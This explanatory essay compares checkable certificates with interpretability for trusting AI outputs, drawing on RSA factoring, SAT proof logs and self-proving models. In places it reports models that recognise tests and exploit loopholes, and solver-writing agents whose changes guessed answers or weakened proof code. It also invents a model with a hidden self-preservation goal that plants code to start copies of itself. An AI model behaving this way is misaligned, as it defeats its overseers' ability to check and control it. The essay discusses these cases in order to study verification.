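# Checkable certificates or interpretability: two ways to trust an AI model

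## Two ways to trust a model's answer

An AI model can correctly answer questions that its users could never have worked out themselves, but its wrong answers can look the same and sound just as confident. Researchers have developed two broad ways to tell correct answers from wrong ones. One is to ask the model for a certificate, which is data that lets a separate program confirm the answer without relying on the model. The other is interpretability, which studies the computations inside the model to learn how it arrives at its answers and what it is likely to do next. The mathematical theory of certificates goes back to the 1980s, while interpretability is younger and has far fewer settled results.

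### The factors of RSA-896

From 1991 the company RSA Laboratories published lists of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to recover the primes. The difficulty of that task is what protects messages encrypted with the RSA method. One of the numbers, RSA-896, has 270 decimal digits, or 896 binary ones. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gave its two factors, of 135 digits each, which he had found on 19 September with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The computation then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

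Anyone can check the factors without knowing any of this by multiplying them, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Part of the check can be done by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. They begin with 6366067 and 6472182 (the latter rounded), and 6.366067 × 6.472182 is about 41.20234, which matches the first digits of RSA-896, 4120234.

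In the theory of certificates, the prover is whoever produces the answer and the certificate, which here means Weis, Claude, the factoring software and the GPUs together. The checker, or verifier, is the program that multiplies and compares. The certificate, or witness, is the pair of factors, so in this case the answer is its own certificate. But a claim that a logical formula has no solution doesn't come with such evidence, so the prover has to supply more. SAT solvers (programs that search for solutions to logical formulas) do this by writing out a log of their reasoning.

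The multiplication is worth doing because it is sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim past it. The three-digit check above is not sound, since 1 and 391 would pass it too. Other checks have a small probability of accepting a false claim. For example, a checker could draw a ten-digit prime at random, divide both RSA-896 and the product of the claimed factors by it, and compare only the remainders. If the product is wrong, it differs from RSA-896 by a number of at most 270 digits, which has at most 29 ten-digit prime divisors. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, so the probability that a false pair passes is less than one in ten million. The checker must draw the prime after the prover has committed to the pair, because a prover who knew the prime in advance could easily construct false factors that pass. Interactive proofs extend this idea to a dialogue in which the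 checker asks random questions and the prover answers them.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the property in general form. For every prover, every input and every wrong output, the checker accepts the output with probability at most *s*, the soundness error. "Every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the checker works. The checker must need less work than an honest prover, because otherwise the user could skip the model and do the computation directly.

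Conversely, a checker is complete if every true claim has a certificate that it accepts. Multiplication is complete as well, since every number that is not prime has factors to exhibit. But completeness does not guarantee that anyone can find the certificate. A checker would immediately accept the factors of RSA-2048, but conventional computers still cannot find them, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Soundness and completeness are properties of the checker, so a separate measure is needed for how often a particular model succeeds. Amit and colleagues call this verifiability, the share of inputs on which the model produces an answer and a certificate that the checker accepts.

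Two things remain that the checker cannot vouch for. One is the specification, the precise statement of what the certificate is supposed to establish. "Two whole numbers whose product is RSA-896" looks adequate until someone submits 1 and RSA-896 itself, so the specification has to add that both numbers exceed 1. A user who wants prime factors must ask for that too, and multiplication does not test for it. (RSA Laboratories built the number from exactly two primes, so any two factors greater than 1 must be those primes, provided one believes RSA Laboratories.)

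The other is the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. Here it consists of the specification, the multiplying program, the compiler or interpreter that runs it, the hardware, and the 270 digits as the user copied them. This short list excludes Claude, the factoring software and the GPUs. A fault in any of those three could have kept the factors from being found but could not have made wrong factors pass.

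### What a test score leaves open

Most evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. Developers report the share that a model gets right. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who puts an algebra question to a large language model (LLM), a model trained to produce text. The model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks and answers 42, and the student has to decide whether to believe it.

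The score is an average over many questions. A model can score 90 per cent by being right nine times in ten on every type of question, or by always being right on nine of ten equally common types and always wrong on the tenth. If the student's question is of the tenth type, the answer is wrong, and the student can't tell this from the score. A better model fails less often, but even at 99.9 per cent it gets one question in a thousand wrong, and the score doesn't show which one. Soundness, by contrast, holds for each input separately, including the student's. A student with a sound checker can run it on the answer 42 and, if the checker rejects it, ask again or find a better model.

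A model's average accuracy on a test is the figure that matters to someone who plans to ask ten thousand questions and can tolerate a thousand errors. But it predicts accuracy in real use only if the questions resemble those in the test and the model behaves the same way in both settings. The second assumption has become weaker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

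### What is inside a model

An ordinary program consists of instructions that one person wrote and another can read. Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units, or "neurons". Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It then passes on the result, called its activation. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so under this rule the activation is 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the neurons compute new activations for each input.

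A developer who has the model can print out every weight and activation, but there are billions of them, and no one chose them for a reason they could state. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that processes images. Its first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. The training procedure finds such features by itself, and no manual lists them.

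Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers try to work out what different patterns of activation represent and how the weights turn one pattern into the next. If they fully succeeded, they could predict what a model does on untried inputs and explain why it gave a particular answer. They have a range of methods for reading a model's internals and some striking partial results, but they are a long way from that goal. Bengio and colleagues still describe the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

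### Certificates and explanations

An easier way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Such text is generally neither a certificate nor a view of the model's internals, though it is easy to mistake for either.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws on earlier work that separates whether an explanation is plausible, meaning it convinces the reader, from whether it is faithful, meaning it describes the process that produced the answer. Suppose a prompt contains several worked multiple-choice questions, and the right option is always A. A model may pick A for the next question because of that pattern, then give sensible reasons without mentioning the pattern. The paper cites research showing that chains of thought can omit factors that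 biased the answer. It also cites a fact-checking study in which LLM explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

A certificate need not be readable, and it can be produced in any way. The factoring record just before RSA-896 is an example. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a number with 260 decimal digits. Anyone could confirm it with a single division, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Lu said of his method only that he had used "good old paper and pencil". The magazine presumed that he had, seemingly without AI, tried primes at random until one fitted. He cannot have found the factor that way, because there are more than 10^127 primes of 130 digits.

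Lu published the real method on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's article *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* on the Czech site Root.cz, Lu had moved a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, to GPUs with the help of Cognition's Devin coding agents, and used some 4,900 GPU-days. For six days the public had two false explanations, one of them a joke, but the factor was as valid then as it is now.

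Whether a text counts as a certificate depends less on its form than on how someone uses it. A prose proof that persuades a tired reader has worked as an explanation, and it becomes a certificate once someone writes it in a formal language and a program checks every step. Zhang and colleagues look for something similar in conversations between people and models, which they call "verifiability without transparency". In their example, a model presents a conference schedule as free of conflicts, and the organiser picks one of its *J* requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*. With a hundred requirements, this minimum is only one in a hundred, but it is known and does not depend on how the model made the schedule or how persuasive its argument is.

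### Is the answer right, and what is the model trying to do?

Multiplying the factors together checks Claude's factorization of RSA-896, and a perfect account of Claude's internals would have added nothing to that check. The account would also have explained little about the digits, because factoring software produced them, rather than the network directly. When the only question is whether a particular answer is right, a sound checker is enough, if one exists.

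A second question can stay open after that. Suppose that a company trains a model to write software, and the training also gives the model the aim of keeping itself running. This is a hidden goal, because the company did not intend it and does not know about it. Companies keep useful models in service, so the model does good work, both in tests and in use. One day a customer asks it to adapt some factoring code to a cluster of GPUs. The model does so, and adds a few lines that will let it start copies of itself on the cluster later. The customer runs the code and checks that the factors multiply out correctly. Although this example is invented, checking the factors in a real case would also leave the code that produced them unchecked.

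The case for needing interpretability is strongest when we want to know what a model is trying to do, because that is a question about the causes of its behaviour, including behaviour that has not happened yet. Checking an answer by multiplication gives no evidence about this, and neither does a high score on a test that the model can recognise as a test.

The two questions overlap. If a model could affect the world only through outputs that a sound checker had passed, against a specification that ruled out every harm, its aims would matter much less. To reach that point in the example, the customer would have needed a certificate for the code as well as for the factors. Conversely, someone who knew that a model was trying to answer honestly would need certificates only to catch its mistakes. How far checking can reduce the importance of a model's aims depends on how many tasks resemble factoring,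 which is about as favourable a case as there is. Its certificate is short, its specification fits in a sentence, and its checker is a line of code, while advice on a medical treatment has nothing comparable.

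## How SAT solvers prove their answers

Many important claims in engineering are that something does not exist, such as an input that makes a circuit give a wrong result, an attack that gets past a set of defences, or a cheaper schedule that meets the requirements. Engineers often settle these claims with SAT solvers. Since 2013, solvers in the main tracks of the annual SAT solver competition have had to provide a certificate with every claim that a formula has no solution.

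### The satisfiability problem

A SAT formula contains variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or "not x". A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. If one does, the formula is satisfiable.

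When a solver answers "satisfiable", it prints the assignment, and a checker confirms that the assignment satisfies each clause. When it answers "unsatisfiable", it has no assignment to print and must supply a proof instead. Trying every assignment is feasible only for tiny formulas, because 100 variables already have more than 10^30 assignments.

The two kinds of certificate can differ enormously in size. *Schur Number Five* (2017) proved that the numbers 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour, and that this is impossible for the numbers 1 to 161. A list of 160 colours certifies the first result, while the certificate for the second takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Better formats could shrink some proofs, but complexity theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short one, as Cruz-Filipe,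 Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) note in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*.

### A worked refutation

Take a formula with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, clause 1 requires y to be true, but then clause 2 fails. So x must be true in any solution, and we add this as clause 5, which consists of x alone. Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and then clause 4 fails. We reached this second conflict without assuming a value for any variable, so the formula has no solution. We record this as clause 6, the empty clause, which contains no literals and so can never hold.

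The only reasoning here is unit propagation. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true, and setting it may force literals in other clauses. Modern solvers guess a value, propagate, and learn a new clause from each conflict. They already derive clauses like 5 and 6 this way, so they can produce a proof log by writing down each clause as they learn it.

In the usual notation x is 1, y is 2, a minus sign means "not" and 0 ends a list. The log of the refutation then has two lines:

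```
1 0
0
```

To check a line, a program assumes that every literal in the new clause is false and propagates. If it reaches a conflict, no solution of the formula can violate the new clause, so the program may add it. This is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. The slow part is finding the clauses to propagate with. The example has only four to choose from, but in practice a single line can require thousands of propagations, according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2017).

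Their format, LRAT, removes the search by numbering the clauses and adding hints:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
5 d 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only the literal 1 (x), and gives clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The last line adds clause 6, the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. The checker goes through the hints in order. It confirms that each hint except the last has exactly one open literal, sets that literal to true, and then confirms that the last hint has none. If a hint is wrong, it rejects the line. For GRIT, an earlier format with the same kind of hints, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp published a complete checker in 25 lines of Python.

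The middle line deletes clauses 1 and 2, which the rest of the proof does not use. Deletions need no checking, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler (2014), in *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, found that deletion information cut checking time by an order of magnitude on medium to hard formulas. In a 491-gigabyte log that Szeider (2026) examined in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, at most 0.2 per cent of the added clauses were in use at any one time.

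### Adding clauses that do not follow

Solvers also take some steps that reverse unit propagation cannot justify. For example, when a formula is symmetric, a solver may add a clause that rules out one of two mirror-image cases. The clause does not follow from the formula, because the excluded case might contain a solution. A refutation can still include it, because a refutation only requires that no step turns a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one.

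Most solvers write proofs in the DRAT format, which allows such steps under a condition called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). The new clause C must contain a literal *l*, called the pivot, that passes a test against every existing clause D containing "not *l*". The test removes "not *l*" from D, joins the remaining literals to C, and checks the combined clause by reverse unit propagation.

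The simplest case is a formula with the single clause "x or y". The new clause "x" passes the check with x as the pivot, because no clause contains "not x". The formula does not imply "x", since it is also true when x is false and y is true. Still, if the formula has any solution, it has one in which x is true.

The general argument is similar. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but violates C. Then *l* is false, and switching it to true makes C hold. The switch could only break a clause D that contains "not *l*". But before the switch, the combined clause held and every literal of C was false, so some literal of D other than "not *l*" was true. The switch doesn't change that literal, so D still holds.

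LRAT covers these steps as well. For every clause that contains "not *l*", the log gives the clause's number with a minus sign, followed by the hints for that test, and the checker makes sure that no such clause is missing. These steps are uncommon. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and their colleagues tested their checkers on proofs from CryptoMiniSat because it used the rule more than competing solvers did, and only 3.3 million of 381 million lines needed it.

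### Which programs must be trusted

Researchers have proved several SAT solvers correct, but *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs* (Heule, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) notes that verified solvers tend to be orders of magnitude slower than the fast unverified ones, which developers keep changing. A proof checker is a much smaller program and can stay the same while solvers improve.

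The standard toolchain therefore has three parts. The solver writes a DRAT log. An ordinary program, usually one called drat-trim, checks the log, discards the lines that the refutation does not need, and writes an LRAT version with hints. A verified checker then reads the original formula and the LRAT log. "Verified" means that its developers have proved a theorem about its code in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. For the checker that Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp built in the proof assistant Coq, the theorem reads, in slightly simplified notation:

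*For every formula c and every log O, if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable.*

Because the theorem holds for every log, neither the solver nor drat-trim belongs to the trusted base. The log could come from a broken solver, a malicious one or a random number generator, and if the checker accepts it, the formula is still unsatisfiable. In Amit and colleagues' terms, the soundness error is zero. Even drat-trim might turn an incorrect DRAT log into a correct LRAT log, which would do no harm.

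Faults in the first two programs can only leave a user without a certified answer, as happened in the CryptoMiniSat test. Drat-trim produced 225 LRAT logs, and a checker verified in the proof assistant ACL2 accepted 212 of them. It ran out of memory on one, crashed on another and rejected 11 as invalid. The slower Coq checker also rejected seven of those 11 and ran out of time on the other four, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the smallest ones were faulty. The 11 formulas may well be unsatisfiable, but these logs do not prove it.

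The trusted base still includes the verified checker, the proof assistant, the compiler, the hardware and the code that reads the formula from a file. A bug in the file-reading code could lead to a correct proof about the wrong formula. So could an error in translating a circuit or a mathematical question into clauses, unless someone proves the translation correct too.

### Checking times and the largest logs

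Verified checkers were at first too slow to use. Heule, Hunt and colleagues describe a proof that took the unverified drat-trim about 1.5 seconds to check and an early verified checker about a week. The verified checker stored its data in lists that it had to read from the start, could not delete clauses, and had to search for the clauses to use in propagation. Their LRAT checker took less than three seconds on the same proof. On a 5.6-gigabyte log, successive versions of the LRAT checker cut the checking time from 89 minutes to just over four. Drat-trim took about 20 minutes to prepare the hints, which list the clauses to use.

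Checking an LRAT log from the solver CaDiCaL now takes less time than solving the formula, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026). In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write a verified LRAT checker, with no human review of the code or the proofs. On 64 large logs, it was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, when both used a single thread. With eight threads, it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It was also about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, an older verified checker. However, cake_lpr's guarantee is stronger because it extends down to the machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler.

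The largest logs come from mathematics. One problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². A SAT solver showed that they cannot. When Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp reconstructed the proof, the log was 175 terabytes, or 389 with hints. Solving took 508 days of processor time, adding the hints took 871, and the verified check took 2,608, spread over a million separate cases. One preliminary step used the RAT rule, which GRIT lacked, so that step remained unverified until the LRAT checkers confirmed it. The ACL2 checker took less than nine seconds.

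The log for Schur number five is about ten times as large, at two petabytes, and *Schur Number Five* reports that a formally verified checker certified it. Certifying the log took a little more than 36 years of processor time, compared with about 14 years for solving the problem.

Few people can store such logs, so the check is hard for others to repeat. Szeider instead checks the log as the solver writes it and stores none of it. He did this for 174 terabytes of logs from the empty-hexagon problem, which concerns how many points in the plane guarantee that six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The result is a theorem in the proof assistant Lean that other Lean proofs can use. Here, too, the soundness theorem covers every possible data stream, including garbled ones. The method's only addition to the trusted base is 171 lines of code that read the stream. Anyone repeating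 the check must still rerun the solver, but no longer needs hundreds of terabytes of disk space.

### From program checking to a competition rule

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp trace this line of work back at least to Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's 1989 paper *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Blum and Kannan proposed checking a program's output each time it runs, which can be far easier than proving that the program is correct on all inputs. From the early 2000s, developers of SAT solvers applied the idea by having their programs write out their reasoning.

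Fast solvers rely on intricate code, and a single wrong "unsatisfiable" can make a faulty chip design look correct. *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* (Libal and Steele, 2017) gives the example of Lingeling, a leading solver in which a bug came to light after years of industrial use. Philipp found that clasp and z3, two widely used solvers for richer kinds of formula, still sometimes report "unsatisfiable" wrongly, and that drat-trim has soundness defects as well.

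The SAT competition introduced a category for certified "unsatisfiable" answers in 2005, and made certificates compulsory in its main tracks in 2013. From 2014 it accepted only DRAT. Solvers can produce DRAT proofs with little effort because the checker does most of the work, so the rule was easy to follow. The drat-trim checker and the hint formats were developed around DRAT. In 2023 the competition also accepted proofs in VeriPB, a format based on inequalities. Some solvers, including CaDiCaL, can now write LRAT directly, so their users can skip drat-trim.

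### Proofs that an answer is optimal

VeriPB, a system for pseudo-Boolean proof logging, treats true as 1 and false as 0, so "x or y" becomes x + y ≥ 1 and "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. A proof step can add two inequalities, multiply one by a positive whole number, or divide one and round up. Adding the two inequalities above gives 2x + 1 ≥ 2, or 2x ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 gives x ≥ ½, and since x is a whole number, x ≥ 1, which is clause 5 of the worked example. Clauses 3 and 4 give x ≤ 0 in the same way, and the two results together yield 0 ≥ 1, a contradiction equivalent to the empty clause.

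Inequalities are good at counting. Suppose that eleven people each need a room of their own and there are ten rooms. Adding up "each person has a room" gives a total of at least 11, adding up "each room holds at most one person" gives at most 10, and the proof is finished. With clauses and reverse unit propagation alone, the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of rooms. (DRAT's extra rule does allow short proofs here, but the solver has to find them.)

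Inequalities also suit optimisation, where a solver claims that no solution has a lower objective value than the one it found. Like "unsatisfiable", the answer "optimal" gives a user nothing to inspect, so the user needs a certificate, which has two parts. If the claimed minimum is 12, the first part is a solution with objective value 12, which the checker can confirm directly. The second is a proof that no solution satisfies both the original constraints and the extra inequality "objective value ≤ 11" (assuming that objective values are whole numbers). CakePB is a verified checker for VeriPB proofs.

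Philipp applied the same principle to clingo, a solver for problems stated as logical rules, and used VeriPB-style steps for some of its internal reasoning. Of 15,693 runs that could produce certificates, 2,987 ended in a claim of optimality. Two separately written checkers accepted the certificates from all but 31 of the runs. The AI agents had used the same problems during development, so the acceptance rate might be lower on new ones.

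### SATLUTION

When every answer comes with a certificate, it matters much less who wrote the solver or whether anyone understands it. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. In their system, SATLUTION, AI agents based on Claude models rewrote the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one agent planned changes and another made them, across whole programs of tens of thousands of lines.

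Each new version had to pass two stages of checks before it could earn any reward for speed. In the first, it had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. In the second, it ran on harder formulas from past competitions. The system tested the assignment for each "satisfiable" answer against the formula, and an external program checked the DRAT proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer. A single wrong answer or invalid proof failed the version.

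In an early trial without fixed rules about what the agents could change, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. Others weakened the code that produced proofs. Either change could have improved a score based only on speed and reported answers, but a guess doesn't come with a satisfying assignment to check. In the main run, four versions failed the tests of answers and proofs, 11 crashed on some formulas and nine were markedly slower.

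No certificate verifies a solver's speed, and the researchers were more wary of how they scored it. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the 5,000-second limit. Yu and colleagues hid this score from the agents until after cycle 33 because they feared the agents would find odd ways to improve it without making the solver better in general.

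They then ran the best versions on the 2025 competition's formulas, which they had not used during development. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the competition's gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The top three also had better PAR-2 scores. These were the researchers' own runs, not official entries, and their hardware was somewhat faster than the competition's, on which the medallists solved 327 and 321. The whole project cost less than $20,000 in computing and model use.

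The work was less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. People wrote the checking and scoring programs, stepped in when the agents got stuck on wrong answers or memory errors, and suggested broader strategies in the later cycles. But the researchers describe their knowledge of solver internals as limited. They could not say how much each change had contributed, because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of code and the changes were too entangled to test separately.

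No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas, but these tests don't prove that the solvers are free of bugs. A user with a new formula doesn't have to rely on the tests, because the solver will write a log for that formula too, and a verified checker can accept or reject the log even if no one knows what the agents changed.

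## The case for certificates

Users of SAT solvers can rely on a certified answer without understanding the solver, and advocates of certificates want the same for AI models in general. Their argument is that soundness, by definition, holds for every prover. The guarantee therefore covers models that nobody understands, models that are mistaken or trying to deceive their users, and future models that nobody has had a chance to study.

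An account of a model's internals goes out of date sooner than a certificate checker. When further training changes the weights, researchers have to find out how much of the account still holds, while the program that multiplies two factors needs no revision. Greater capability also helps the user. A stronger model finds certificates that a weaker one would miss, but it is no better at getting a false claim past a checker that is sound even against unlimited computing power.

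### Explanations that people can check

A similar argument applies when the checker is a person. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reviewed studies of people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. Designers hope that explanations will help the person see when the advice is wrong, so that the person and the system together do better than either alone. The studies had mostly failed to find this benefit. Fok and Weld theorize that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that spelling out the system's reasoning doesn't help by itself.

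Suppose a system classifies a maze as solvable. If it also draws a route to the exit, anyone can confirm the answer in seconds. A map of the pixels that most influenced the system might describe its processing faithfully, but a person would still have to solve the maze to check the answer.

Fok and Weld add that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation lets a judge confirm that a defendant will not reoffend next year. Their theory also concerns people deciding whether to accept a particular answer. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps making the same mistake needs a faithful account of the model's processing, even if that account does not help verify any answer.

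### Three things a certificate can establish

Suppose a haulage company uses an AI model to plan its deliveries. The model could supply a certificate that today's schedule meets all the company's requirements, which would establish that an answer is correct. It could instead write a scheduling program and prove that every schedule it produces will meet the requirements. That would establish that an artefact, the program, meets a specification. Or the firm that runs the model could prove that the schedule came from the model the company pays for, which would establish that a stated computation was run.

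None of these can replace the others. A certificate for today's schedule doesn't show that tomorrow's will be correct. A proof that the advertised model produced the schedule doesn't rule out one driver being assigned two lorries at the same time. And a correct schedule might have come from a cheaper model or a clerk instead of the advertised model.

All three are relative to a specification. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes checking that an output meets a specification from checking that it is right about the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct. Koomullil does not attempt the second check, which would require a formal description of the relevant part of the world.

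### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues propose training the model itself to prove to a verifier that its answers are correct. They call the result a self-proving model. Its verifiability, β, is the probability that the verifier accepts on a randomly drawn input.

This definition does not mention the correct answers. A developer can therefore estimate β on questions that nobody has solved, simply by running the checker, and the estimate gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Let *c* be the probability that the model answers correctly, and *s* the soundness error. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong. The probability that an answer is right and accepted is at most *c*. The probability that it is wrong and accepted is at most *s*, because the checker accepts each wrong answer with probability at most *s*. So β ≤ *c* + *s*, or

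*c* ≥ β − *s*.

If a model has a verifiability of 96 per cent and its checker has a soundness error of 1 per cent, the model must be right at least 95 per cent of the time.

The probability that an accepted answer is wrong is at most *s*/β, because at most a share *s* of all answers are both wrong and accepted, and a share β are accepted. In the example this is about 1 per cent. But with the same checker, a model that is always wrong could reach a verifiability of 1 per cent, and every accepted answer would then be wrong. Asking again after each rejection also raises the risk of accepting a wrong answer. If a model gives 100 wrong answers and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 63 per cent. A much smaller *s* reduces both risks, and a checker can achieve it by repeating its random tests. Three independent repetitions reduce 1 per cent to one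 in a million.

### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested their methods on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the certificate is the pair of coefficients 4 and −5. The checker makes two tests:

- 18 divides both numbers: 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
- The coefficients produce 18: 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18.

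The first test shows that 18 is a common divisor. To see that no common divisor is larger, let *d* be any number that divides both 252 and 198. Then *d* also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it divides their difference, 18. A divisor of 18 cannot exceed 18. The same argument works for any pair of positive numbers, so the soundness error is zero.

Both tests are necessary. The number 9 divides 252 and 198, but no whole-number coefficients produce it, because every combination of the two numbers is a multiple of 18. Coefficients do exist for 36, since 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36, but 36 does not divide 198. (The specification must also ask for a positive number, or −18 would pass.)

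The checker is complete as well, because suitable coefficients exist for every pair. Euclid's algorithm finds them by repeated division, keeping track of how each remainder arises from the original numbers:

- 54 = 252 − 198
- 36 = 198 − 3 × 54 = 4 × 198 − 3 × 252
- 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

The next division, 36 by 18, leaves no remainder, so the algorithm stops. Other pairs need more divisions, but the checker always does the same few operations.

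### Three ways to train a self-proving model

Transcript learning starts with records of an honest prover convincing the checker. For the GCD, Euclid's algorithm can serve as the honest prover, and the checker sends no queries, so a transcript is just the sequence 252, 198, 18, 4, −5. The developer generates many such transcripts and trains the model on each one from left to right. At every position in the answer and the certificate, training makes the model more likely to write the correct next symbol. Afterwards, a user supplies the two inputs and the model continues the sequence.

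This training increases the probability that the model reproduces an honest transcript exactly. That probability is a lower bound on verifiability, because the checker accepts every honest transcript and may accept others. For example, −7 × 252 + 9 × 198 is also 18, so a model that wrote −7 and 9 would pass, although its answer would count as a mistake in transcript learning. Amit and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of transcripts needed, which grows with the square of the certificate's length. The proof assumes a simpler optimisation problem than training a real neural network, but it suggests why short certificates are easier to learn.

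If no fast honest prover exists, a developer can sometimes choose the certificate first and build a problem from it. For example, multiplying two primes produces a factoring problem whose solution is already known. But a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the problem generator and then fail on problems from elsewhere.

Annotated transcript learning trains a model on examples that include some of the working before the certificate. Here the working is the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, up to a fixed number. The trained model writes similar steps before its coefficients, and a simple program removes them before the checker sees the result, so errors in these steps cannot affect soundness.

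Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback does without transcripts. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input, such as 252 and 198.
2. Let the model write an answer and a certificate, while a copy of the checker asks whatever questions the proof system requires.
3. Run the checker on the result.
4. If the checker accepts, adjust the weights to make what the model wrote more probable. If it rejects, leave them alone.

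On average, step 4 moves the weights in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. Let *p*(π) be the probability that the model produces the transcript π. Verifiability is the sum of *p*(π) over all transcripts that the checker accepts. The gradient of *p*(π), meaning its direction of steepest increase, equals *p*(π) times the gradient of log *p*(π). So if the developer samples transcripts from the model and averages the gradient of log *p*(π), counting rejected transcripts as zero, the expected result is the gradient of verifiability.

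This method requires neither correct answers nor an honest prover. But a model that never produces an acceptable certificate never changes, so the researchers started with a model already trained by transcript learning. Developers have since widely adopted the method for large language models, calling it reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. There, the checker often just compares the final answer with a known one, which rewards the model for a correct answer but doesn't teach it to prove that the answer is correct.

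### Being right and being able to prove it

The experiment used a small language model with 6.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and inputs up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested each version on 1,000 pairs kept out of training.

| Training method | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no certificates |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
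| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement learning run took a month and four days on one GPU, while annotated training took just over an hour. The models trained on annotations also learned more than how to copy the steps they were given. A model that could only imitate a fixed number of steps would fail whenever Euclid's algorithm needed more, and the trained models outperformed such a model at every number of steps tested.

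Because the soundness error is zero, every accepted answer is correct, and the difference between the two columns is the share of inputs for which the model was right but could not prove it. After transcript learning, that share was 38.5 per cent. The checker rejected 39.7 per cent of the model's answers, but only 1.2 per cent of all its answers were wrong, so about 97 per cent of the rejected answers were correct. With annotated training, the checker rejected 4 per cent of answers, and about a third of those were wrong. A user of either model can trust an accepted answer completely, but a rejection gives little reason to do more than ask again.

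One reason for the gap is probably that the model can use shortcuts to find the answer but not the certificate. The model reads numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit alone shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This often narrows down the GCD considerably. The coefficients in the certificate depend on all the digits of both numbers.

Learning to write certificates also lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Someone who needs as many correct answers as possible, and doesn't need to know which ones are correct, would do better with the model that doesn't write certificates.

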